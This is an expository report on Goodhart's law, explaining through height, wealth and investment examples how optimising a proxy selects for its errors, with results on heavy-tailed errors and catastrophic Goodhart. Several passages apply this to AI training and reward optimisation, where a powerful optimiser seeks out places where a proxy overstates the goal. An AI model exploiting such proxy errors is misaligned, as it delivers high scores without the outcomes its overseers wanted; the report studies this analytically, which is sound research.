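# Extremal Goodhart: why hard optimisation of a proxy fails in the extremes, and what feedback can correct

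## Goals, proxies and optimisation pressure

A proxy is a measure that people use in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. Height, for example, is a proxy for basketball ability. A coach picking a team from strangers does well to choose the tall ones, because height helps in the game and, across the heights a coach ordinarily meets, taller people tend to play better. But height is only a rough guide to ability. Men of 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m) have won the National Basketball Association's most valuable player award, and a random 7-foot man in his twenties would probably play well, but not well enough for the league.

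The rule fails outright at extreme heights. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m). A pituitary disorder caused his extreme height, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A coach who chose from everyone in the world by height alone would have picked a man who could hardly play.

### Goal, proxy and error

The goal, V, assigns each outcome a number for how much the optimiser's principal (the person or organisation that the optimisation is meant to serve) wants it. The proxy, U, is the measurable quantity that the optimiser raises instead. The error, X, is the proxy minus the goal for a given outcome, so U = V + X.

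The subtraction makes sense only if proxy and goal share a scale, and centimetres do not measure playing ability. One simple solution is to express both as standard deviations from their averages, where the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely a quantity spreads. Suppose men average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm. A man of 189 cm is two standard deviations above average, so U = 2. If his ability is only 1.2 standard deviations above average, V = 1.2 and his error is X = 0.8. Another man of the same height may play better than expected for his height, which makes his error negative. Over the whole population the errors average zero. Wadlow's height gives a score of almost 14, and his ability was surely below average, so his error was at least as large as the score itself.

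Notation for the goal and the proxy varies between papers. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses G for the goal and M for the metric. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) at one point uses U for the goal and V for the proxy, the reverse of the usage here.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly someone selects outcomes for a high proxy value. The simplest measure is a threshold. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a "regulator" (their word for whoever does the choosing) fixes a number c and allows only states of the world in which the proxy is at least c. Raising c raises the pressure. With the figures above, a team that considers only men over 189 cm keeps about 2.3% of them, and raising the threshold to 196 cm leaves about 0.13%.

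A second measure is best-of-N, which means drawing N candidates at random and keeping the one with the highest proxy value. The pressure grows slowly with N, as the table below shows.

Both measures suit a chooser who picks from a fixed pool. Engineers who train an AI system usually do something else: they alter the system so that some outputs become likelier and others rarer. For that case the natural measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which gives the distance between the distribution of outcomes after optimisation, P, and the distribution before it, Q:

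KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more likely optimisation has made outcome x. The formula averages the logarithm of this ratio over the outcomes the optimised system produces. If optimisation has changed none of the probabilities, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats.

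KL divergence also puts the other two measures on a common scale. A threshold that keeps a fraction p of outcomes makes each remaining outcome 1/p times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln(1/p). Keeping the top 1% therefore gives a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. For best-of-N, let u be a candidate's rank in the population, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random draw has density 1 at every u, and the best of N has density N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first over the best-of-N distribution gives a divergence of ln N − (N−1)/N, if no two candidates tie.

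Applied to height, with the same average of 175 cm and standard deviation of 7 cm, and with a bell curve for the distribution, best-of-N gives these values:

| Candidates (N) | Tallest, on average | Standard deviations above the mean | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 186 cm | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 193 cm | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 198 cm | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 209 cm | 4.9 | 12.8 |

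Searching a million candidates instead of a thousand takes a thousand times as much work and adds about 11 cm to the result, while the divergence more than doubles. Divergence measures how far a system has moved from its starting point but not in which direction, so two systems can have the same divergence when one has become much more useful and the other much less.

### Light and heavy tails

How much a search gains as it widens depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of very large values shrinks as the values grow. Heights and fortunes, for example, have very different tails.

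On the bell curve above, about 1 man in 44 is taller than 189 cm, 1 in 740 is taller than 196 cm and 1 in 32,000 is taller than 203 cm. Each further 7 cm cuts the number of men by a larger factor (17, then 43), whereas an exponential curve would cut it by the same factor every time. A distribution has a light tail if its tail shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, so the bell curve has a light tail.

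Fortunes thin out much more slowly. As a rough model of the rich, suppose that each doubling of wealth divides the number of people with at least that much by 2.8. Raising the threshold from 1 million to 2 million then removes about 64% of the people above it, but raising it from 10 million to 11 million removes only about 13%, and each later step of one million removes a smaller share. A tail like this, which shrinks more slowly than any exponential, is called a heavy tail.

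The tallest of a thousand men is typically a centimetre or two taller than the second tallest. In a group of a thousand of these rich people, the richest has at least 1.6 times the wealth of the second richest about half the time, and occasionally ten times as much. The tail of a proxy's errors can resemble that of heights or that of fortunes, and the proxy behaves very differently under optimisation pressure in each case.

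### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the common name for the failure of proxies under pressure, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. An unsigned web page, *Goodhart's law* (2018), gives what reads as a first-person account by the economist Charles Goodhart. In this account, each country chose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income in cash terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Oil shocks and a property bust could explain some of that, but the breakdown looked worst in the aggregates that central banks had targeted.

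Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England, according to a profile in the trade publication Central Banking, when he presented his observation at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings in 1976, traces the first mention of the law to his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". Three decades later, *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (Goodhart, 2006) still stated the law in the same form: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. If the first-person account is genuine, he meant the law as a throwaway line and based it on only limited observations.

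Later writers stated the law more broadly. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

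Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, says that the social scientist Donald Campbell probably preceded Goodhart. Campbell was concerned with people exploiting the measures by which others judged them, while Goodhart was concerned with an inference about an economy that failed when the rules changed. The slogan covers both cases, which is part of its appeal, but it offers no mechanism for the failure, and without one nobody can tell how far a given proxy can be optimised before it fails.

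### Four kinds of failure

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. He and David Manheim described them more formally the following year. They were writing about policy and machine learning as well as AI safety, but thought the problem was especially critical for AI, because how much these failures matter depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy.

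Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for error, so the results fall short of what one would expect from the proxy. A team that drafts on height alone gets players who are better than average but, as a group, worse than one would expect from their height.

In extremal Goodhart, as in the Wadlow example, extreme values of the proxy occur in conditions unlike those in which people found that it tracked the goal.

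Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to advance a goal by changing a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain.

In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with different aims manipulates the proxy because someone else relies on it. For example, college basketball players who know that scouts prefer height have added inches to their official measurements.

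The regressional and extremal kinds can occur when someone only selects among existing outcomes, while the causal kind requires an intervention in the world and the adversarial kind requires another agent. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the kinds often occur together, and that their categories do not match what Goodhart or Campbell originally discussed. Demski and Garrabrant observe that most people who cite Goodhart's remark have the adversarial kind in mind.

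Demski and Garrabrant also suggest a rough order in which the failures start to appear as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. They offer this as a rule of thumb and do not derive it. If the order is even approximately right, a proxy that has caused only mild disappointments under weak optimisation has passed a test for regressional failure but has barely been tested for extremal failure.

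### The narrow and the loose sense of "extremal"

Writers use "extremal Goodhart" in two senses. The loose sense covers any case in which the proxy is very high but the result falls short of the goal. The narrow sense covers only those cases in which the search has moved outside the conditions where the proxy was tested. Manheim and Garrabrant use the narrow sense, as do Demski and Garrabrant, who compare the difference between regressional and extremal failures to that between interpolating within a data set and extrapolating beyond it.

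The loose sense groups together failures that share a symptom, a high score and a poor result, but need different responses. A coach whose 7-foot recruit turns out merely decent has met a regressional failure. He should expect less of the next tall recruit, but he should still take the taller of two strangers of ordinary build, because expected ability still rises with height, only less steeply than he had hoped. A coach choosing between Wadlow and a man of 2 metres should take the shorter man, and discounting height uniformly would not have led him to that choice. The loose sense also includes rare large errors, which can ruin a search even when conditions do not change.

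Wadlow's height itself shows that the conditions had changed. On the bell curve used above, he is almost 14 standard deviations from the average. The odds of a height that extreme are worse than 1 in 10^40, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived, so ordinary variation among healthy men would not have produced him. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and the same process that lengthened his legs damaged them. From here on, this report uses "extremal Goodhart" only in the narrow sense.

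## How selection turns unbiased errors into overestimates

Regressional Goodhart occurs even if the proxy's errors average zero.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an executive asks her analysts to estimate the value of three investments. Their estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors on any given investment average zero over many such studies. She chooses the investment with the highest estimate, and on average it earns less than the analysts estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

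If two options are both worth 0, and a separate coin toss makes each estimate either 1 too high or 1 too low, three of the four equally likely pairs of estimates contain at least one +1. The higher estimate is therefore +1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5, although each estimate on its own averages 0. Errors cancel on average for a fixed option, but choosing the highest estimate favours options whose errors are positive. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, to derive the general rule that the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the highest true value.

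Smith and Winkler's basic example has three options with a true value of zero and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the executive who picks it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations. With 30 such options the average is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. With a thousand it is 3.2, by the same calculation as for the tallest of a thousand men.

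The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the best one then tends to be chosen for its value rather than for a lucky error. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures first published for this case, which were too low because of an error in the simulation. When the true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22) and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.21 and the success rate rises to 92%. The overestimate is thus largest when the options are equally good, in which case it doesn't matter which one is chosen.

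The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the "curse" is an over-optimistic estimate and does not mean that the optimiser decides badly. That is one reason to keep the forecast and the choice apart. He also agrees that it resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

Berman and colleagues formally separate how much a person overestimates the option he picks from how much value he loses by not picking the best one, which they call regret. Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 8, but a test puts A at 9 and B at 11. A manager who picks B expects 11 and gets 8, so he has overestimated his choice by 3. He would have got 10 from A, so his regret is 2. Regret depends only on which option he picked, not on how high its estimate was. In their simulations, where the estimates were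 equally noisy for all options, picking the highest estimate kept regret lowest, but the best way to correct that estimate varied with how much the options differed.

### The normal case

If all the options are equally good, the one with the highest proxy value is the one with the largest positive error. Usually the options also differ in how well they meet the goal, so a high proxy value is evidence of both a high goal value and a large positive error. In the simplest case, Manheim and Garrabrant's model of regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise.

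Let V and X be independent, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let U = V + X. How much of a high U comes from V? The two parts have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so a given value of U is no more likely to come from one than from the other. Their averages, given U, must be equal. Since the two parts add up to U, each average is half of it:

E[V | U] = E[X | U] = U/2

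If the spreads differ, the goal's share of U is its share of the variance:

E[V | U] = U · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

Here σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of the goal and the error. In Smith and Winkler's example, the options are equally good, so σ_V is zero, the share is zero, and the winning estimate is entirely error.

The averages for best-of-N selection follow from this. The proxy is the sum of two independent standard normals, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The best of ten draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen item therefore has an average proxy value of 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18, and half of that, 1.09, is goal value. The table gives the averages for larger pools, along with the highest goal value in each pool.

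| Candidates (N) | Proxy of the chosen item | Its goal | Its error | Highest goal in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Between the first row and the last, the chosen item's error more than triples, and so does its value on the goal. Anyone who takes the proxy at face value therefore overestimates the goal by more as the pool grows, with no upper limit. But at every pool size, the chooser still gets about 71% of the value he would get if he could see the goal directly. The chance that the chosen item is worse than average on the goal is exactly 1/(N+1) for N candidates, so it falls from 1 in 11 with ten candidates to about one in a million with a million.

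Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental of their four kinds because every inexact measure produces it. In the normal case it is also mild, since more optimisation never lowers the expected value of the goal. The only reason to stop searching is that it uses resources.

### The tails come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant equate regressional Goodhart with the effect Gregory Lewis described in his 2014 LessWrong essay *Why the tails come apart*. Lewis started from the observation that people who are extreme on a good predictor are seldom equally extreme on what it predicts. For example, the players with the fastest recorded tennis serves are very good, but they are not the best players of their time.

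One possible explanation is that more is not always better. A very tall player may lose agility, or a player who works on his serve may neglect the rest of his game. Lewis guesses that such hidden trade-offs are common, but he thinks the pattern is too widespread for them to explain all of it, so he offers another explanation that doesn't require them.

Suppose that wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which matter equally, are independent and are normally distributed. A population with ten people 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence would have around 500 people at 3 standard deviations. The average member of the smarter group is richer. But the most conscientious of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5, while the most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above, for a total of 6. The richest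 person therefore probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group.

Lewis also estimates the size of the shortfall, but he mistakenly uses R-square as the multiplier instead of the correlation. He writes that with an R-square of 0.5, someone 4 standard deviations above the mean on the predictor should be only 2 above it on the outcome. That would be right for a correlation of 0.5. R-square is the correlation squared, so an R-square of 0.5 means a correlation of about 0.71, as between U and V in the table above, and the expected outcome is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean.

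A higher correlation delays the divergence but does not prevent it. The mathematical result comes from Sibuya's *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (1960). As Engelke, Kabluchko and Schlather (2012) state it, if two normal quantities have any correlation below 1, their maxima become independent as the pool grows. In a large enough pool, the item with the highest proxy value is therefore almost certainly not the one with the highest goal value.

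The overlap between the top items by proxy and the top items by goal can shrink slowly as selection gets harder. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, an item in the top tenth by proxy has about a 69% chance of being in the top tenth by goal. For the top hundredth the chance is 54%, for the top ten-thousandth 36%, and for the top millionth about a quarter. Lysenko, Roy and Waeber also found slow convergence when they simulated a skewed distribution related to the normal.

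The result also relies on the normal distribution and does not hold for correlated variables in general. Some quantities stay linked at their extremes, which is why *Second-order expansions for maxima of dynamic bivariate normal copulas* (2017) describes independence at the extremes as the biggest weakness of normal models of dependence, because in risk management they may understate the chance of two extreme events happening together.

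This is consistent with the table, because the best item by proxy is still very good by the goal, even though it is very unlikely to be the best. Lewis argues similarly that when people compare charities, some lower-ranked charity is probably better than the top one, but nobody knows which, so the top one is still the best choice. In the same way, one should bet on a player of 6 feet 11 inches (2.11 m) over one of 6 feet 4 inches (1.93 m). He thinks the main lesson is to be less confident, and perhaps to spread money across charities sooner.

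### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, a powerful agent that optimises a proxy U for a goal V will in effect seek out the places where U exceeds V. This can happen without any ill will or desire for error, because the agent looks for high values of U, and those are unusually common where U overestimates V.

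The optimiser's curse, as Smith and Winkler describe it, concerns analysts who estimate a value imperfectly. The combined version extends it to mistakes in the definition of the proxy. More data can reduce noise but cannot correct a wrong definition. If a coach measures Robert Wadlow again, he gets the same height. The search also need not go through a list of options. Arbital's example is gradient ascent, which improves a score through many small steps, each in the direction that raises it fastest. These steps follow upward errors in the score along with anything else that raises it. A wider search has more chances to find an error, which is why the idea appears in arguments about AI systems with slightly wrong values.

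Arbital also shows how a search can favour options because they are poorly understood. In its example, five actions are worth $10 each and another five lose $20 each. All the estimates are unbiased, but their standard deviation is $2 for the good actions and $100 for the bad ones. The highest estimate among the good actions will be about $12. At least one bad action will have a higher estimate about 90% of the time, so a chooser who trusts the estimates will usually lose $20.

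Optimisation selects for error even when the quantities are normally distributed, as the error column of the table shows, but this does not necessarily harm the goal. Arbital's entry on Goodhart's Curse says that nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. It credits Scott Garrabrant with the observation that for two correlated normal quantities, picking the highest value of one is still the best way to get a high value of the other. The ten actions turn out badly because their errors are unequal and the options with the largest errors are also the worst.

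### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length. Before looking at the estimates, the chooser writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values of the options. She also writes down how accurate the estimates are. She then uses Bayes' rule to combine the two with the estimates themselves, and ranks the options by the result. In the normal case this amounts to pulling each estimate part of the way back towards the prior average, m:

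revised estimate = m + w · (U − m), where w = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

The weight w is the goal's share of the variance, as before. For the best of a thousand candidates in the table, w is ½ and m is 0, so the chooser lowers her estimate from 4.58 to 2.29, which is what she gets on average.

Choosing by the revised estimates does not recreate the problem, provided the chooser's model is right. One reader of the post objected that it would, because the revision only produces a new batch of estimates. The original estimates are unbiased in the sense that, for a given true value, they average out to it. But the chooser knows the estimates and not the true values. The revised figure is the average true value across all the cases in which she would have seen these same estimates. Which option comes top depends only on the estimates, so the revised figure already takes that information into account.

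If every option has the same prior and the same accuracy, shrinkage moves all the estimates toward the prior mean by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. The chooser still picks the same option but expects a different value from it. Lewis's advice to choose the option with the highest estimate assumes this situation.

When some estimates are more accurate than others, shrinking them can change which option looks best. Suppose the true values average 0 and have a standard deviation of 100. If the error in one option's estimate has a standard deviation of 50, the estimate gets a weight of 0.8, and an estimate of 100 shrinks to 80. If the error in a more speculative option's estimate has a standard deviation of 200, the weight is only 0.2, and an estimate of 300 shrinks to 60. The chooser should take the first option, although its original estimate is a third as high.

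A commenter on the same post imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One is labelled 50 and holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, and each label shows that number plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of these nine labels is 60, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

Shrinkage gives the right answer here without anyone opening a box. The nine numbers average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. Real differences between the boxes therefore seem to account for about 7% of the variance. With a weight of 0.07, the 60 shrinks to 49.4, just under the 50 on the safe box. Estimating the prior from the data in this way is called empirical Bayes. Nine numbers are very few for such an estimate, though, and slightly different rolls could have left the revised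 figure above 50.

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after the winners have been selected. Choosing the winner on one part of the data and estimating its value on another avoids the need for a prior. Berman and colleagues found that one such method, cross-fitting, removed bias best when the options were similar, but such corrections usually make the estimate less precise. Splitting the data also helps only against noise, because if the proxy itself is wrong, both parts contain the same mistake.

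Arbital objects that the Bayesian remedy assumes the prior and the error variances are correct, and that a wide search will tend to find any large flaw in either. Suppose the chooser believes that the errors for all thousand candidates in the table have a standard deviation of 1, but for ten of the candidates it is really 3. Those ten make up 1% of the pool, yet one of them has the highest proxy value slightly more than half the time. When that happens, its proxy value averages about 6.2. The chooser halves this and expects a goal value of 3.1, but the correct weight for such a candidate is one tenth, and its goal value averages only 0.6.

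Her shrinkage has not protected her, and checking twenty random candidates before the search would probably not have warned her, because she would have missed all ten bad ones about four times in five. The formula also assumes normally distributed errors that do not depend on the goal. Without that assumption, the correct revised estimate can fall as the proxy rises.

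## Why rare large errors decide what hard optimisation yields

Suppose the goal values of a large population of items follow the standard normal distribution. The proxy measures the goal perfectly, except that one random item in 1,000 gets a proxy value 20 too high. A proxy value of 3 then means a goal value of 3, but an item with a proxy value of 18 is faulty and has a goal value of −2.

In best-of-N selection, a faulty item wins whenever the pool contains one. If the pool contains several, the best of them wins, because they all have the same error. The averages are as follows:

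| Candidates (N) | Chance of a faulty item in the pool | Proxy of the chosen item | Its goal | Highest goal in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 14.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 19.9 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 21.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

A pool of 100 candidates usually has no faulty ones, so the search does almost as well as one that selects on the goal directly. A pool of 3,000 has about three faulty candidates, and the winner is the best of those three instead of the best of 3,000. A pool of 10,000 has about ten, so the search does about as well as a search of ten sound candidates. The winner's goal value peaks at a pool size of about 150 and returns to that level only at about 50,000. The proxy value rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the drop.

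The correlation between proxy and goal is about 0.85 here, higher than the 0.71 for the normally distributed errors in the earlier table. Yet the candidate with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 has an average goal value of 1.4 instead of 2.3. Correlation averages over the whole population, but the result of a wide search depends on the few items with the largest errors.

### One extreme value or two moderate ones

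*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that as a chooser raises the proxy threshold for keeping items without limit, the outcome depends on the tail of the error. Heights and fortunes illustrate why.

Suppose two men have a combined height of 3.92 m. On the bell curve used earlier, both being 1.96 m tall is about 8,000 times as likely as one being 2.17 m and the other an average 1.75 m. Now suppose two people from the earlier model of the rich, in which everyone has at least 1 million, have 100 million between them. One having 99 million and the other 1 million is about 3,000 times as likely as each having 50 million. A large total usually comes from two moderately large parts when the tails are light, as on the bell curve, but from a single extreme part when they are heavy.

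A proxy value is the sum of the goal value and an error. If both are normally distributed, an item with a very high proxy value probably has a fairly high goal value. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal value does not, the item probably has a very large error and an ordinary goal value.

Theorem 5 in the paper makes this exact. It requires V and X to be independent and has three further conditions:

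- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential. This means that if X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows. The sum is then large almost only when one of the two is large by itself, and there are two ways for that to happen. The condition is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail.
- The goal's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. Formally, t^p · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) approaches 0 for some p greater than 1.

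Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V] as the threshold t rises, so items that pass a very high threshold are on average about as good as items picked at random.

The proof compares how likely items with different goal values are to pass the threshold. Suppose the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, and the threshold is 100. An item with V = 1 needs an error of at least 99, and an item with V = −1 needs at least 101. Errors above 99 are only 6% more common than errors above 101, so selection barely favours the better item, and it favours it even less at higher thresholds. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the better item would be about 600 million times as likely as the worse one to pass a threshold of 10.

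For the rest of the range, Kwa and colleagues show that very low goal values are too rare to matter. Items with both a fairly large goal value and a fairly large error are also rare, because a high total is more likely to come from one extreme value. Items that reach the threshold almost entirely through their goal value are rare too, because the goal has the lighter tail.

Theorem 6 covers the opposite case. V and X are again independent, V has a finite average but no upper limit, and Pr(X > t+1) / Pr(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows, so an error above t becomes ever less likely to also exceed t + 1. The expected goal among the items that pass then grows without limit as the threshold rises. For any level c, an item with V above c + 1 can pass with an error at least one unit smaller than an item with V below c needs. As the threshold rises, the smaller error becomes overwhelmingly more likely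 than the larger one, and the share of passing items with V below c approaches 0.

Errors with an exponential tail fall between the two theorems, because the ratio in Theorem 6 approaches a constant above 0. If V is standard normal and the error is exponential with an average of 1, the average goal value levels off at 1. The exponential is light-tailed by the usual definition, so a light tail does not guarantee unlimited gains unless it is lighter than every exponential.

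Kwa and colleagues call the outcome of Theorem 5 "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that optimisation ends with no gain, not that it does harm. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix to the online posts from which the paper grew, proves that independent error can never make selection worse than random. A higher goal value always makes it easier to pass the threshold, so the items that pass cannot be worse on average than the population. How bad it is to gain nothing depends on the population. For example, a coach whose search returns an average man still has no basketball player.

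*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses "catastrophic" differently. It states that best-of-N does not suffer "severe catastrophic Goodhart" for a class of distributions that includes many with heavy tails. It contrasts this with training under a KL penalty, where the proxy can become arbitrarily high with almost no divergence. But the best-of-N result limits only how fast the proxy value can grow with N. It does not show that the goal improves, and the goal can still return to the average it would have without selection.

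### Limits and practical ranges

The one-in-1,000 example has the lightest possible error tail, since no error exceeds 20. Any item with a proxy value above t must have a goal value above t − 20, so the goal value grows without limit as t rises, as in Theorem 6. But at a threshold of 10, practically every item that passes is faulty, and the average goal value is 0, as Theorem 5 gives for heavy tails. At a threshold of 20 the average is 0.8. At 25 it is 5.2, but only about one item in 3.5 billion passes, so someone choosing among a few thousand candidates won't see the growth that Theorem 6 describes.

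Conversely, a heavy tail can do no damage at the values of N reached in practice. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a bounded goal with errors that followed Student's t-distributions, a family of bell-shaped curves with heavy tails that get lighter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom rises. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the goal peaked and then declined before N reached 512. With 30, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually return to its unselected average.

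Kwa and colleagues ran a similar simulation with up to 65,536 candidates. The goal's standard deviation was usually twice the error's. With normal errors, the goal kept rising as the number of candidates grew. In six other combinations, the error followed a t-distribution or a lognormal distribution (a heavy-tailed distribution whose logarithm is normal). The goal began to decline at roughly 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of these, and only near the end of the range in the sixth. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, the goal never rose noticeably above its starting level.

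Gui and colleagues also prove a bound on how early anyone could notice such a problem. Suppose two proxies differ only in how the goal behaves among the top fraction δ of items. A pool of N candidates contains at least one of those items with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is at most Nδ, and otherwise the two proxies give the same result. A fault in the top thousandth therefore has little effect until N approaches 1,000. An engineer who tested the proxy in the example with 10, 30 and 100 candidates would see steady improvement, but would be wrong to conclude that 3,000 would be better still. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest pool tested.

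*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* notes that if the error's tail falls in large jumps, the average goal may not approach any limit. The example has one such jump, and the goal rises, falls and rises again. With an endless series of rarer and larger faults, it could keep rising and falling forever.

### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked whether proxy and goal stay correlated among the items that score highest on the proxy as selection becomes stricter. In what they call weak Goodhart, the correlation falls to zero and further optimisation is useless. In strong Goodhart, the correlation becomes negative and further optimisation does harm.

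The simplest case has a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent exponential error. Once the threshold exceeds 1, the correlation is zero and the expected goal stays constant. If the error averages 0.1, the expected goal levels off at 0.9. This is weak Goodhart, where further optimisation wastes effort but does no other harm. When the goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation also approaches zero, but extremely slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising.

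With the same bounded goal and a power-law error, whose tail shrinks as a fixed power of the error's size, the average goal value of the selected items first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to its unselected average of 0.5. Along the way, the correlation between proxy and goal among these items becomes negative. Suppose the error's density falls as x^(−3.5) and the threshold is 10. An item with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and an item with a goal value of 1 needs at least 9. Errors above some large x average 5x/3, so the passing items with a goal value of 0 have an average proxy value of 16.7, while those with a goal value of 1 average only 16.0. Raising the threshold then removes a larger share of the good items than of the bad ones.

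El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw from this a rough rule that the fraction of items selected should be no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. A correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal would then allow selecting the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require 0.99995. The rule is too strict in general. In the one-in-1,000 example, it forbids selecting less than the top 63%, although the goal keeps improving until the pool has about 150 candidates. In one of their own cases, where both goal and error follow power laws, the harm began only at around the top one in four million.

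Power laws can also help. If the goal has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top items approaches 1 as selection gets stricter, so the proxy becomes more reliable. This could be true for a venture investor, whose best company may be worth more than all the others together, if the errors in his estimates have a lighter tail than the companies' values.

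El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not find a proof for lognormal errors and a bounded goal. In their numerical results, the goal rose, fell and then rose to a new high, but they warn that the computations may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it cannot last, because Theorem 5 applies here and implies that the goal must end at its average without selection.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, changed the definitions so that they depend mainly on what happens to the goal. They call the effect benign if the correlation disappears but the goal still approaches its maximum. It is weak if the expected goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. The same situation can therefore have different names in the two papers:

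| Situation | The goal under ever stricter selection | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, independent normal error | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential error | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then returns to its unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Heavy-tailed error, with the largest errors where the goal is worst | Ends at its lowest possible level, or falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

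The last case is the only one in which selection leaves the chooser worse off than a random pick would, and in that case the error is not independent of the goal.

### Errors that depend on the goal

The most doubtful assumption is that the error is independent of the goal. In extremal Goodhart, the unfamiliar conditions tend to affect both, as Wadlow's pituitary disorder did. A student who gets the exam questions in advance has a large error in her mark, and has probably also learned less because she had less reason to study. Models with independent error therefore cover regressional Goodhart but not extremal Goodhart.

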